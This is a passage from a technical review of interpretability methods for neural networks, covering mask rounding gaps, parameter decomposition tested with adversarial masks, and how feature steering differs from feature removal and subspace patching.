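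### Measured gaps in logic gate networks

Researchers have measured the rounding gap more directly in logic gate networks, which classify images using simple operations such as AND and OR. A gate with two binary inputs can perform 16 possible operations. During training, each gate computes a weighted average of all 16, using continuous versions such as the product ab for AND. After training, each gate keeps only the operation with the largest weight.

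Suppose a soft gate has weights of 40% for AND, 35% for OR and 25% for XOR. With inputs 1 and 0, the three operations output 0, 1 and 1, so the gate outputs 0.6. Rounding keeps only AND, which has the largest weight, and the output becomes 0. But OR and XOR together outweighed AND during training, and training adjusted later gates to the combined output.

*Mind the Gap* (Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) compared the accuracy of differentiable logic gate networks before and after rounding. Adding random noise to the choice of operation and using straight-through gradients reduced the difference in accuracy by 98%. DiscoGP combines the same two techniques, so the result supports its design.

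The size of the gap in logic gate networks is weak evidence of its size in language-model circuits. A logic gate network learns all its gates together, so gates throughout the network can come to depend on each other's mixed outputs. Circuit researchers usually freeze the model's weights and train only the masks, so later components cannot adapt to earlier ones being partly masked. On the other hand, small changes in the strength of a language-model component can matter, which gives a soft mask more opportunity to improve its score by rescaling components.

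### Masks and gradients on a common benchmark

Mueller and colleagues compared uniform gradient sampling with gradient scores on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The benchmark evaluates only circuits that researchers could cut out of the model, so any loss from rounding affects the result. It tests each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of a model's connections to all of them, and calculates how far faithfulness is from 1 at each size. The circuit-model distance is the area under the curve of these differences plotted against circuit size, and 0 is the best score.

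The benchmark also includes a small model with a known circuit. For this model, a method's score is the probability that it ranks a random connection in the circuit above a random connection outside it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Method | GPT-2, two names | Qwen-2.5, two names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
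| Plain gradient | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Exact patching of single connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

The trained mask matches the best gradient methods on the two-names task but does worse than all of them on multiple choice, possibly because the multiple-choice dataset has only 260 questions. A mask with a separate value for every connection can fit peculiarities of a few prompts that do not recur in the test.

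Exact patching does poorly outside GPT-2, even though it measures the true effect of each individual removal. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, and they note that it tests connections one at a time. Masks account for combinations of connections, which should give them an advantage, but they did not beat integrated gradients in these tests.

This conclusion seems to conflict with the Edge Pruning results. Bhaskar and colleagues used two-names sentences built on 30 templates and compared the circuits left after removing 96.6% of GPT-2's connections. The circuit found with the plain gradient had a KL divergence of 3.47 from the full model, while the circuit found with the mask had a divergence of 0.25. On the benchmark, the plain gradient and uniform gradient sampling tie on GPT-2.

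Much of the difference could come from how the benchmark calculates its scores. It measures the area over the proportion of connections kept, so half of the range consists of circuits that keep more than half of the connections. If a method's circuits reproduced none of the behaviour at any tested size up to 2% and all of it from 5% upwards, its circuit-model distance would be only about 0.03, which is what both methods scored in GPT-2. Large differences between the tiny circuits that masks are meant to find can therefore have little effect on the score. Edge Pruning's circuits in CodeLlama-13B contained less than 0.04% of the connections, which is smaller than any size the benchmark tests.

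The benchmark also uses a mask differently from a circuit study. It must rank the connections to obtain circuits of ten sizes, while mask training is designed to sort them into two groups. If most multipliers are close to 0 or 1, the small differences within each group may mean little. A mask trained for one circuit size can therefore perform poorly at another, even if the circuit it was meant to find is good.

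Gradients are still much faster than soft masks. In Edge Pruning's test on 200 examples, the plain gradient took 21 seconds and the mask took 46 minutes. Mueller and colleagues could not fit uniform gradient sampling into memory for their two larger models. The memory problem comes mainly from masking every connection, since Haider and colleagues masked components instead and ran their method on Llama-3.1-8B with a single 40-gigabyte GPU.

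Later entries to the benchmark improved on these baselines by combining methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition based on the benchmark, reports that the most effective strategies were averaging the results of several methods and filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. The variation between Edge Pruning's 12 runs suggests that averaging and filtering could help with masks too. But averaging rounded masks produces fractions again. A connection that appears in 7 of 12 circuits has an average of 0.58, so a researcher has to choose another threshold and test the resulting circuit, which may not match any of the 12.

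## What do partial removals test that complete ones miss?

In a circuit search, researchers eventually have to round multipliers between 0 and 1 to one or the other. But partial removals can also test whether a network uses some part of its weights on a given input. If it does not, weakening that part by any amount should leave the output unchanged. Researchers in parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simple pieces, use this requirement to decide which pieces matter.

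### Splitting a weight matrix

A weight matrix W turns an input vector x into an output vector Wx. Parameter decomposition writes the matrix as a sum of pieces:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Each piece multiplies one output direction, u_c, by the dot product of the input x and one input direction, v_c. If the dot product is 2, the piece adds 2u_c to the output. The matrix is the sum of these pieces, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. Giving each piece a multiplier m_c changes the matrix to Σ m_c u_c v_cᵀ, so a multiplier of 0 replaces the piece's contribution with zero.

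*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) trains a second network, the importance function, to predict how far each piece can be removed on each input. An importance of 0 means removing the piece completely should not change the output, and an importance of 1 means the piece must stay at full strength. Training penalises high values because the function could otherwise predict 1 for everything. An earlier method estimated importance with gradients, but the researchers abandoned that approach, partly because of errors like those Syed and colleagues had measured.

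### Two pieces that cancel

Suppose that, on some input, piece A adds 1 to the output, piece B subtracts 1, and everything else contributes 3. If we multiply A's contribution by a and B's by b, the output is 3 + a − b.

| Mask | a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kept | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Both at half strength | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Only A removed | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Only B removed | 1 | 0 | 4 |
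| Only B at half strength | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

Removing either A or B alone changes the output, but a researcher who removed all the supposedly unneeded components at once would conclude that the network needs neither.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) describes a more extreme way to pass the joint test. A decomposition could contain a separate piece for every training text, built only to reproduce the model's output on that text. For each text, the importance function would mark that text's piece as needed and the rest as removable. Removing the rest together would give the right output every time, but the pieces would be a lookup table unrelated to how the model works.

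Their stricter requirement is that the output stay approximately the same for every mask between the predicted importance g_c and 1. They write these masks as

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c)r_c

where each r_c can be any number from 0 to 1. A piece with an importance of 0.3 can have any multiplier from 0.3 to 1, while a piece with an importance of 1 always stays fully on. The cancelling pair meets the requirement exactly only if both importances are 1. The lookup table fails because partly restoring the pieces for other texts ruins the output.

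Removing A alone is a complete removal, so testing every combination of complete removals would also expose the cancelling pair. Intermediate strengths reveal something new only when a piece's effect does not change steadily with its strength. If later layers turn a piece's strength *a* into an output of 4*a*(1 − *a*), the output is 0 with the piece fully on or fully off, but 1 at half strength. Continuous masks also let gradients guide a search for harmful masks, which is useful because ten thousand pieces have 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ subsets, far too many to test.

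Even this requirement does not guarantee completeness. In an OR combination, where either of two pieces is enough to produce the behaviour, marking one as fully important and the other as unimportant meets the requirement, because the important piece always stays on. The piece marked unimportant could still produce the behaviour if the other were removed.

### Random masks and adversarial search

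Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), the 2025 method, draws every r_c at random and trains the masked network to match the original. One random mask per training step was enough. In toy models, SPD recovered the mechanisms that the researchers already knew were there.

Random masks rarely come close to the worst case when there are many pieces. Suppose 500 unneeded pieces each add 0.1 to the output and another 500 each subtract 0.1. Their contributions sum to zero whether all are kept or all are removed. Random masks typically change the output by about 0.9, but keeping all the positive pieces and removing all the negative ones changes it by 50.

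The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore searches for harmful masks as well as sampling random ones:

1. Start with a value of r_c for every piece.
2. Run the masked network and measure the KL divergence of its output from the original model's.
3. Use the gradient to change each r_c in the direction that increases the divergence, keeping it between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat from the second step.

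During training, VPD makes three of these updates before each change to the pieces and the importance function. It carries the harmful mask over to the next training step to save time. To evaluate the finished decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues start new searches and run them longer.

Gradient errors matter less here than in attribution patching, because researchers use the gradient only to choose which masks to test, then measure each mask's effect by running the network. The largest divergence a search finds is therefore a lower bound on the largest possible.

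### Results in a 67-million-parameter model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which contain about 28 million of those parameters, into about 10,000 pieces. The decomposition used an average of 205 pieces at each token. Based on the dimensions they give, the importance function has roughly 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model.

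The table shows the average loss on text outside the training set. The last column gives the share of the original training compute that the intact model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Mask | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces fully on | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Importance above 0 rounded up to 1 | 2.94 | 12% |
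| Importance above 0.1 rounded up to 1 | 2.95 | 11% |
| Importances used directly as a soft mask | 2.99 | 9% |
| Importance above 0.5 rounded up to 1, the rest set to 0 | 3.02 | 8% |

Random partial removal was a milder test than complete joint removal. A random mask leaves a piece with an importance of 0 at half strength on average, so the model still has much of what the importance function scores as unneeded. The loss of 2.84 is therefore weak evidence about whether the model can work with those pieces fully removed.

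The figures also include a rounding gap, which the circuit studies in the previous section did not report. Rounding every nonzero importance up to 1 lowers the loss from 2.99 to 2.94, while rounding at a threshold of 0.5 raises it to 3.02. The definition of importance helps explain the difference. A piece with an importance of 0.3 should tolerate any multiplier from 0.3 to 1, so turning it fully on stays within that range and restores some of the original model. A threshold of 0.5 sets the same piece's multiplier to 0, which is outside the range.

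Neither result predicts how rounding would affect a circuit found with a soft mask, because VPD does not train on the soft-mask score. Bushnaq and colleagues write that it would be trivial to get almost perfect scores with both soft and rounded masks by training on them directly. Such high scores would not mean the decomposition had captured more of the model's computation.

Adversarial masks gave much worse results. The researchers ran each search on a batch of 128 texts of 512 tokens.

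| Search steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the search had found a mask that made the predictions much worse than that, using only changes that the importance function had predicted to be harmless. A decomposition can therefore have a modest loss under random masks and still fail badly under a carefully chosen one.

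Training on many different masks made VPD less sensitive to how researchers tested it. They compared it with transcoders, auxiliary networks trained to imitate MLP blocks. Some transcoders were trained on clean inputs, without errors from imitations of earlier blocks. These transcoders added as little as 0.18 to the model's loss when tested on clean inputs, but about 2.9 to 3.5 when their inputs contained those errors. VPD added between 0.32 and 0.42 in both tests, and also when the researchers replaced only one block at a time.

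### Small circuits that fail under adversarial masks

Bushnaq and colleagues also used the pieces to look for circuits behind single predictions. On the prompt "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for a small set of pieces that would still predict "her", once with only soft masks and once with random and adversarial masks.

| Circuit | Run with its soft mask | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
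|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pieces, found with soft masks | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |
| 150 pieces, found with random and adversarial masks | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six pieces form two plausible routes. One carries to the next position the information that "princess" is female, and the other responds to the verb "lost" and favours a pronoun. The same pieces also predict "her" when "lady" replaces "princess". But the adversarial search made the prediction collapse in only four steps. Searching with random masks alone did not solve the problem, since the 14-piece circuit it produced also fell below 0.0005.

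The small circuit is still sufficient to produce "her" when everything else is off, but the adversarial test refutes the further claim that the other pieces are irrelevant. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, the six pieces do not suppress other routes through the network that favour different words. They also see a probability well above the model's own as a sign that a circuit is unfaithful, but the larger circuit reaches a probability of 1.000 with its soft mask, so this sign does not distinguish the two circuits.

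A second example compares the masks with removal from the original model. On a short expression in angle brackets, the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing the layer-1 attention output pieces at the last position lowers this to 0.015. When the researchers removed the same pieces from a circuit found with adversarial search, the closing bracket's probability fell to 0.021 under adversarial masks but stayed at about 1.000 with the soft mask. The soft mask did not show a strong dependence that ordinary removal revealed. The close match between 0.015 and 0.021 may be partly luck, because adversarial masks tend to lower the probability anyway.

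The forum announcement, also called *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, argues that these results cast some doubt on most circuits found by other methods. The tests support a narrower conclusion because they involve circuits fitted to single prompts in one small model, and a mask fitted to one prompt can fit coincidences more easily than one that has to work on thousands. Running an adversarial search on a published circuit, such as the 26 heads for the two-names task, would test the broader claim directly.

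### How much robustness is enough?

Bushnaq and colleagues do not think a decomposition should have to withstand every possible mask. In theory, a network can contain more circuits than it has neurons, with only a few in use at a time. Each idle circuit adds a little interference, but the total normally stays small because the positive and negative contributions largely cancel. An unrestricted search over masks could keep the positive interference and remove the negative, as in the example with 1,000 pieces. Every idle circuit would then count as important, although the network hardly uses it.

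To keep a mask from exploiting accidental interference on a single text, the researchers require each evaluation search to use the same r_c for a piece across all the texts in a batch. A mask that exploits such interference on one text should do little harm on the others. The divergence of 40.2 comes from a search with this restriction, so interference peculiar to a single text is unlikely to explain it. The mask could still depend on accidents of that batch, and applying it to new texts would show how much of the damage is systematic. The researchers list the lack of robustness as a limitation and suspect that much greater robustness is achievable.

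They don't settle how much robustness is enough, but suggest considering which removals people are likely to make. For example, a developer might delete pieces that matter only for biology texts. That choice is unlikely to match a mask tuned to damage other texts, so moderate robustness may be enough for the edit to work as intended. A claim that no combination of the supposedly unneeded pieces affects the output is much stronger, and the 320-step search refutes it for this model.

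### Editing a single piece

If the pieces correspond to real mechanisms, changing one should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on emoticons such as ":)". They found six pieces in one matrix that responded to the first character of an emoticon but rarely to the same character elsewhere. For one of the six, they kept the direction it reads and replaced the direction it writes with a direction that favours the letter "o". The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

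They compared the edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. For the same probability of "o", they measured how much each method changed the model's other predictions:

- A LoRA trained on 10 examples disturbed nearby tokens less than the manual edit did, but disturbed unrelated text more.
- A LoRA trained on 947 examples did better than the manual edit on both measures.

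The manual edit needs no training examples, but the decomposition it relies on took 400,000 training steps. The researchers call the example cherry-picked because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated pieces. The edit also does not show that removing the piece would leave the model unable to complete emoticons, since five similar pieces remain.

*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project, retrained selected pieces of the same model, using the same decomposition. It reports that performance improved immediately after the retraining switched to the one piece whose label mentioned only German. This is encouraging, but it is a single exploratory case.

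### Frequent circuits and larger models

In the discussion of the announcement, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one reader asked whether VPD depends on pieces that matter for only a few tokens. The reader worried that the most important circuits, including those behind deception, might be active much more often. One of the researchers replied that VPD had found two pieces that direct attention to the previous token and are important at almost every position. But he or she acknowledged that VPD would struggle to separate several circuits in one layer if the model used all of them all the time.

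*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) tested VPD on one matrix from each of three larger models and compared it with the paper's own method, ASPD, which ties each piece to a feature in the model's activations. In one test, a language model had to pick the odd one out of five texts, four on which one piece was active and one on which a different piece was active. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Another test removed pieces to change a chosen feature and measured how selective the change was relative to removing random pieces, so a ratio of 1 means no better than random.

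| Model | Odd one found, VPD | Odd one found, ASPD | Editing ratio, VPD | Editing ratio, ASPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 62% | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 57% | 0.9 | 6.7 |

In the two largest models, VPD's pieces were no easier to interpret than chance, and removing them was no more selective than removing random ones. Tuning could explain some of this. Cao and colleagues gave the penalty on importance the same weight in all three models, whereas VPD's developers call that weight one of the most sensitive settings and advise adjusting it for each model. However, Cao and colleagues report that adjusting the penalty automatically did not change their conclusions.

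They also tried VPD without its random and adversarial masks, with mixed results, and left such masks out of ASPD. ASPD instead learns to reproduce a matrix's output with all inactive pieces removed together, and does not require the pieces to add up to the original matrix. Two inactive pieces that cancel each other out would pass that test, because it always removes both. ASPD's higher scores are good evidence that its pieces are easier to interpret and edit, but they do not establish that researchers could remove its inactive pieces in any combination without changing the output.

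## Does steering show what removing a feature would do?

The masks in the previous section kept every piece between fully off and fully on, but researchers often steer with much larger amounts of a direction than the network produces itself. A strong change in behaviour under such steering does not show that the network normally relies on that direction, or that removing it would stop the behaviour.

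### Three edits to one direction

Let h be the residual stream at one token and v a direction of length 1. The dot product v·h gives the feature's value z, which is how much of that direction the stream contains. Researchers edit it in three ways:

- Steering adds a fixed amount, h + αv, which changes the value from z to z + α.
- Projecting out subtracts whatever is there, h − (v·h)v, which changes the value to 0.
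- Setting the feature to a value q observed on another input, h + (q − v·h)v, changes the value to q.

Projecting out is zero replacement applied to a single direction, and the third edit is activation patching applied to a single direction.

Suppose the behaviour has strength max(0, z − 5), and z ranges from 0 to 3 on natural inputs. The table starts from z = 3.

| Edit | New value | Behaviour |
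|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 |
| Steer with α = 7 | 10 | 5 |
| Project out | 0 | 0 |
| Set to any natural value | 0 to 3 | 0 |

Steering has an effect of 5, but removing the feature has no effect because later layers don't respond to it below 5. The gradient at z = 3 is also 0, so in this case it correctly predicts the effect of removal, unlike steering.

Steering a feature can also have little effect even when the network depends on that feature. If the behaviour is min(z, 1), steering z from 3 to 10 changes nothing, but projecting the feature out eliminates the behaviour. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) cites a similar finding by Lindsey that removing a sparse-autoencoder feature affected a model's performance much more than doubling it did.

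### A feature that steers strongly

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested a published feature of Gemma-2-2B that tends to be more active when a question names a film, song, city or basketball player the model has no information about. The behaviour they studied was abstention, meaning a reply that gives no real answer, such as "I don't know".

The first experiment repeated the published steering. This adds a vector along the feature's direction, with about twice the norm of the residual stream, from the last token of the name to the end of the prompt. Abstention on 400 questions about unknown entities rose from 33% to 79%.

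In a test on another 400 questions, the feature was set to a chosen value at only the last token of the name. Without an edit, the model abstained on 37.0% of the questions. Setting the feature to 15.5, near the top of its natural range, raised abstention to 38.5%, a difference small enough to be chance. Setting it to 117.8, a value the published steering reaches, raised abstention to 49.0%, but the feature's highest value without an edit was 31.7.

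These results don't require a threshold, although they resemble the threshold example. The smaller edit raised the typical value by about 11 and the larger one by about 112. If abstention rose in proportion to the value, the smaller edit would add 12 × 11/112, or about 1.2 percentage points, close to the 1.5 that Che and Li measured. With or without a threshold, this feature's natural variation at this token accounts for little abstention. Much of the original 46-point effect probably came from steering several tokens at once.

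A companion feature responds to entities that the model knows. The model's accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher when questions used an entity's common name rather than a rare alias, such as "BFP4F" for the game Battlefield Play4Free. Copying the whole residual stream at the name's last token from the common-name prompt into the alias prompt recovered 10.6 points, so the useful information was at that location. This feature did not carry it, since copying only the feature's value lowered accuracy by 0.2 points.

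### Installation, removal and rescue

Che and Li measure separately whether a feature is enough to produce a behaviour and whether the model depends on it. They pair an input c₁ that tends to show the behaviour with a matched input c₀ that does so less. Let Z₁ and Z₀ be the feature's natural values on those inputs, and let Y(c, z) be the behaviour on input c with the feature set to z. If Δ is the average difference in behaviour between the two unedited inputs, then

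installation = average of [Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)] / Δ

removal = average of [Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₁, Z₀)] / Δ

A ratio of 1 means that swapping the feature's value accounts for the whole difference. "Removal" here means replacing that value with the feature's value on the matched input, not with zero.

A third test, downstream rescue, edits an earlier layer so that both the feature and the behaviour change, then restores only the feature. In one case on Llama-3.1-8B, the earlier edit lowered the number of abstentions from 299 to 249 out of 400, and restoring the feature brought the number back up to 262. Restoring the feature thus recovered 13 of the 50 lost abstentions, a rescue ratio of 0.26.

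The researchers applied these tests to the two entity features and to one direction in each of Gemma and Llama, the difference between the average activations for unknown and known entities. They also tested 147 published features for subject–verb agreement across six layers of the small model Pythia-70M.

| What they edited | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement features, written through the decoder | 0.946 | 0.951 | 0.877 |
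| Agreement features, values matched exactly | 0.799 | 0.981 | 0.560 |
| Llama direction | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Gemma direction | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Gemma unknown-entity feature | 0.122 | 0.073 | Not tested |
| Gemma known-entity feature | 0.049 | 0.195 | Not tested |

The single Gemma features transferred little of the difference in abstention, although the estimates are imprecise because there were only 148 pairs. The 95% interval for installing the unknown-entity feature runs from −0.10 to 0.34, which rules out the feature transferring most of the difference but not a third of it.

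Installing the Llama direction had a larger effect than removing it, while the reverse was true in Gemma. In Llama, installing the direction raised abstention on questions about known entities from 30% to 70%, but removing it lowered abstention on questions about unknown entities only from 75% to 72%. The Llama result resembles an OR combination, and the Gemma result resembles an AND. Self-repair could also hide part of the effect of removal in Llama. But a simple OR does not explain why rescue was weak in Llama, because restoring either part of an OR should restore the whole behaviour.

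The agreement features scored close to 1 on all three tests when the researchers wrote their values through the autoencoder's decoder. Random sets of features, matched for number and how often they are active, changed the metric by at most 0.65 logits, compared with a natural difference of 7.32. But the researchers edited 147 features at six layers, which is a much larger intervention than editing one feature at one layer, so the result does not show that individual features would pass.

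The result also depends on how feature values are written into the model. The decoder method adds each feature's direction multiplied by the desired change in its value. Because features overlap, the values the autoencoder then computes from the edited stream differ slightly from the intended ones. The second method adjusts the stream until the values match almost exactly, but it produced weaker installation and rescue. Later layers take the residual stream as input, not the autoencoder's feature values, so matching those values more closely does not necessarily reproduce the model's own state.

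A refusal direction did change the model's behaviour when set to a natural value, so single-direction edits within the natural range can work.

### Controls of equal size

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compared steering with the natural change it is supposed to imitate. They gave models ten worked examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, followed by a new word. They also made a shuffled version of each prompt, in which the answers no longer matched the words. They tried to restore the correct behaviour on shuffled prompts by adding a function vector, which is an average of selected attention heads' outputs on correct prompts.

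The scores below come from 64 new prompts per model. A score of 1 is the effect of copying the correct prompt's activations at the final token, in the chosen layer and every later layer.

| Edit at the chosen layer only | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the correct prompt's activation | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steer by the size of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
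| Steer at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Add other task-related directions of equal size | 0.612 to 0.665 | −0.316 to 0.085 |
| Add a random direction of equal size | 0.175 | Within the same range |

At full strength, the steering vectors were 77 times the size of the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. Dividing Qwen's score of 0.544 by 77 gives 0.007, which matches the effect measured at natural size. The effect of strong steering may therefore be a tiny effect scaled up, with no separate mechanism that switches on at high strength. In Llama, the same calculation gives 0.032, about twice the measured effect.

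The equal-size controls test whether the particular direction matters. It did in Llama, but in Qwen, directions taken from other tasks or from differences between prompts worked at least as well as the steering vector. Comparing Qwen's steering vector only with a random direction (0.544 against 0.175) would have wrongly suggested that the effect was specific to the task.

Directions of equal length can also disturb a model by very different amounts. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found that some directions changed output probabilities up to 70 times as much as others. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore also used controls that disrupted the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vector did. The steering vectors shifted behaviour by 0.124 on average, while all the controls shifted it by close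 to zero. *SteerCheck* (2026) likewise compares interventions matched for their effect on the output.

Steering along a random direction can also disrupt a model's output. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the measure of social events in generated stories by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. Comparing a steered model only with an unsteered one would not separate this general disturbance from the effect specific to the chosen direction.

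Even a steering effect that is perfectly specific to a feature does not show that the network uses the feature. In the threshold example, no other direction produces the behaviour, but the network never uses the feature on natural inputs.

### When later steps use the edited value

Shih and colleagues also built a case in which an edit clearly changes something the model uses. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to track a state through a series of moves and write it down after each one. One bit of the state depended on the order of the moves. They changed the models' internal representation of that bit without changing the written text.

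If the model uses the edited bit, its next state should be the edited state with the next move applied. This happened on 80% and 91% of test items in two versions of the task, compared with about 2% for control edits of the same rank. When the researchers changed the next move, the model's next state changed to match. An edit that only pushed the model towards a fixed answer would not have done this.

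Steering the same model with a function vector produced the intended next state on 64% of new items in the first version of the task. But at most 13.4% of the vector's squared length lay in the directions that held the bit. Two edits can therefore produce similar answers while changing largely different parts of the model's state.

### Steering and removing the same direction

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, steered and removed one direction in Llama-3.3-70B. The prompts were requests that conflicted mildly with the model's trained values, such as a request for a message with an unkind premise, and the model often replied with a clarifying question. The direction was the average activation before clarifying questions minus the average before other replies.

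Adding the direction at layer 40 raised the number of clarifying questions from 20 to 43 out of 50 test items, and subtracting it lowered the number to 0. When Jalal-Kamali removed the direction by projecting it out at all 80 layers, the number fell from 21 to 9 out of 50. With the training and test items swapped, it fell from 23 to 5.

This is good evidence that the direction contributes to the behaviour on ordinary inputs, but it also shows how steering can overstate the effect of removal. At the strongest negative setting, the amount subtracted was about as large as the whole residual stream, so it pushed the feature's value past zero in almost every case. Setting the value to zero at every layer instead left some of the behaviour in place.

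Projecting out a random direction had almost no effect, but this control is weak. The stream has 8,192 dimensions, so its component along a random direction is typically only about 1% of its length (1/√8192), and removing that component changes the stream very little. A stronger control would remove an unrelated direction along which the stream has an equally large component.

### Flat regions in activation space

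Real networks can behave like the threshold example. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually blended one prompt's activation into another's after the first layer. The output barely changed within a region, then changed sharply at its boundary. The boundaries were sharper later in training and in larger models.

If removing a feature leaves the activation inside its region, the output will hardly change, even if steering further in the same direction would cross the boundary. If the removal crosses the boundary, the gradient will underestimate its effect, as it does with saturation.

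Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested whether the distance to a boundary depends on the direction. In six models, they turned an early activation towards a chosen direction without changing its length, until the response near the end of the network exceeded a threshold. They compared directions for concepts such as gender and wealth with mixtures of two of them, and summarised the result with an exponent p. If the two directions are equally sensitive, an even mixture has to move the activation

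2^(1/2 − 1/p)

times as far as either direction alone, where distance is the sine of the angle. An exponent of 2 means that the mixture and the single directions are equally effective.

In Gemma-2-9B, the median exponent was 2.30 for concept directions and about 2 for random ones, so the mixture had to go only about 5% further. The difference appeared in all six models but was small. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret it as evidence that networks correct small errors while staying sensitive to real features, though they acknowledge that flat regions could have another cause. They also caution that if steering along a direction produces an interpretable change, this does not establish that the direction is a feature of the model.

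### The subspace patching illusion

Some problems remain even when an edit is restricted to natural values. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that setting a direction to the value it takes on another input can activate a route that the network does not normally use.

They built a small network that turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The first number has no effect on the output. The second could affect it but is always 0, so the output always equals the third number, x.

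The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 ignores the third number. Copying the value along v from input 5 into input 1 changes the hidden numbers from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch therefore produces the output for input 5 without changing the third number, which carries the information. This happens because the first number differs between the inputs, and the patch transfers part of that difference to the second number, which can change the output.

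Removing this direction is just as misleading. On input 5, projecting it out gives (2.5, −2.5, 5) and lowers the output from 5 to 0. But setting both of the first two numbers to 0 leaves the output at 5. So a direction can pass both the installation and removal tests even though the network does not need the components it lies in.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the two-names task. They trained a direction so that copying its value would make the model predict the wrong name. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference. A reduction above 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

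| Location in layer 8 | Whole activation | Learned direction | Direction without its disconnected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

The learned direction in the MLP had a large effect, even though replacing the whole activation slightly helped the model. Removing the part of the direction that the next weight matrix ignores eliminated most of this effect. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream less prone to this problem, and Che and Li edited the entity and agreement features there.

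Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Several of them had developed the training method that found the direction. They argue that such directions reflect how a network really represents information across many neurons, and that the test for illusions can reject good explanations. In the small network, the third number alone is the obvious correct direction. After removing the part of that direction that has no effect on the output, copying from input 5 into input 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. The direction keeps only 20% of its effect, so it would count as an illusion.

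They also point out that the MLP patch changed GPT-2's choice on only 4.2% of prompts, and they regard this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that because several components contribute to this choice, one that shifts the logit difference by half is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

The test is flawed, as the reply points out, but the comparison with the whole activation does not depend on it. Replacing the entire MLP activation did not weaken the behaviour, whatever the direction represents, so the effect of patching only part of it is poor evidence that the model needs this layer for the task.

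Tanyel and Ayvaz turn this comparison into a general check by proving that, to first order, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching all of it. Patching one part can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole only if patching the rest has an effect of the opposite sign. For example, if the activations on two inputs differ by (1, 0) and the metric's gradient is (0, 1), patching the whole difference has no effect, but patching the part along (1, 1)/√2 has an effect of 0.5 and patching the part along (1, −1)/√2 has an effect of −0.5.

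Training a direction to have the largest possible effect favours such combinations. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested fourteen models and found that training the direction to match the effect of the whole activation instead, with no other changes, removed most of the excess. By this standard, the effect of even the successful residual-stream direction in GPT-2 is somewhat inflated, at 140.7% compared with 123.6% for the whole activation.

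### From control to removal

Steering can show that adding a certain direction at a certain strength changes a behaviour. That may be all a developer needs if the model will keep running with the steering in place. Claiming that the model uses the feature requires evidence from values the feature takes naturally, preferably with the whole activation as a reference.

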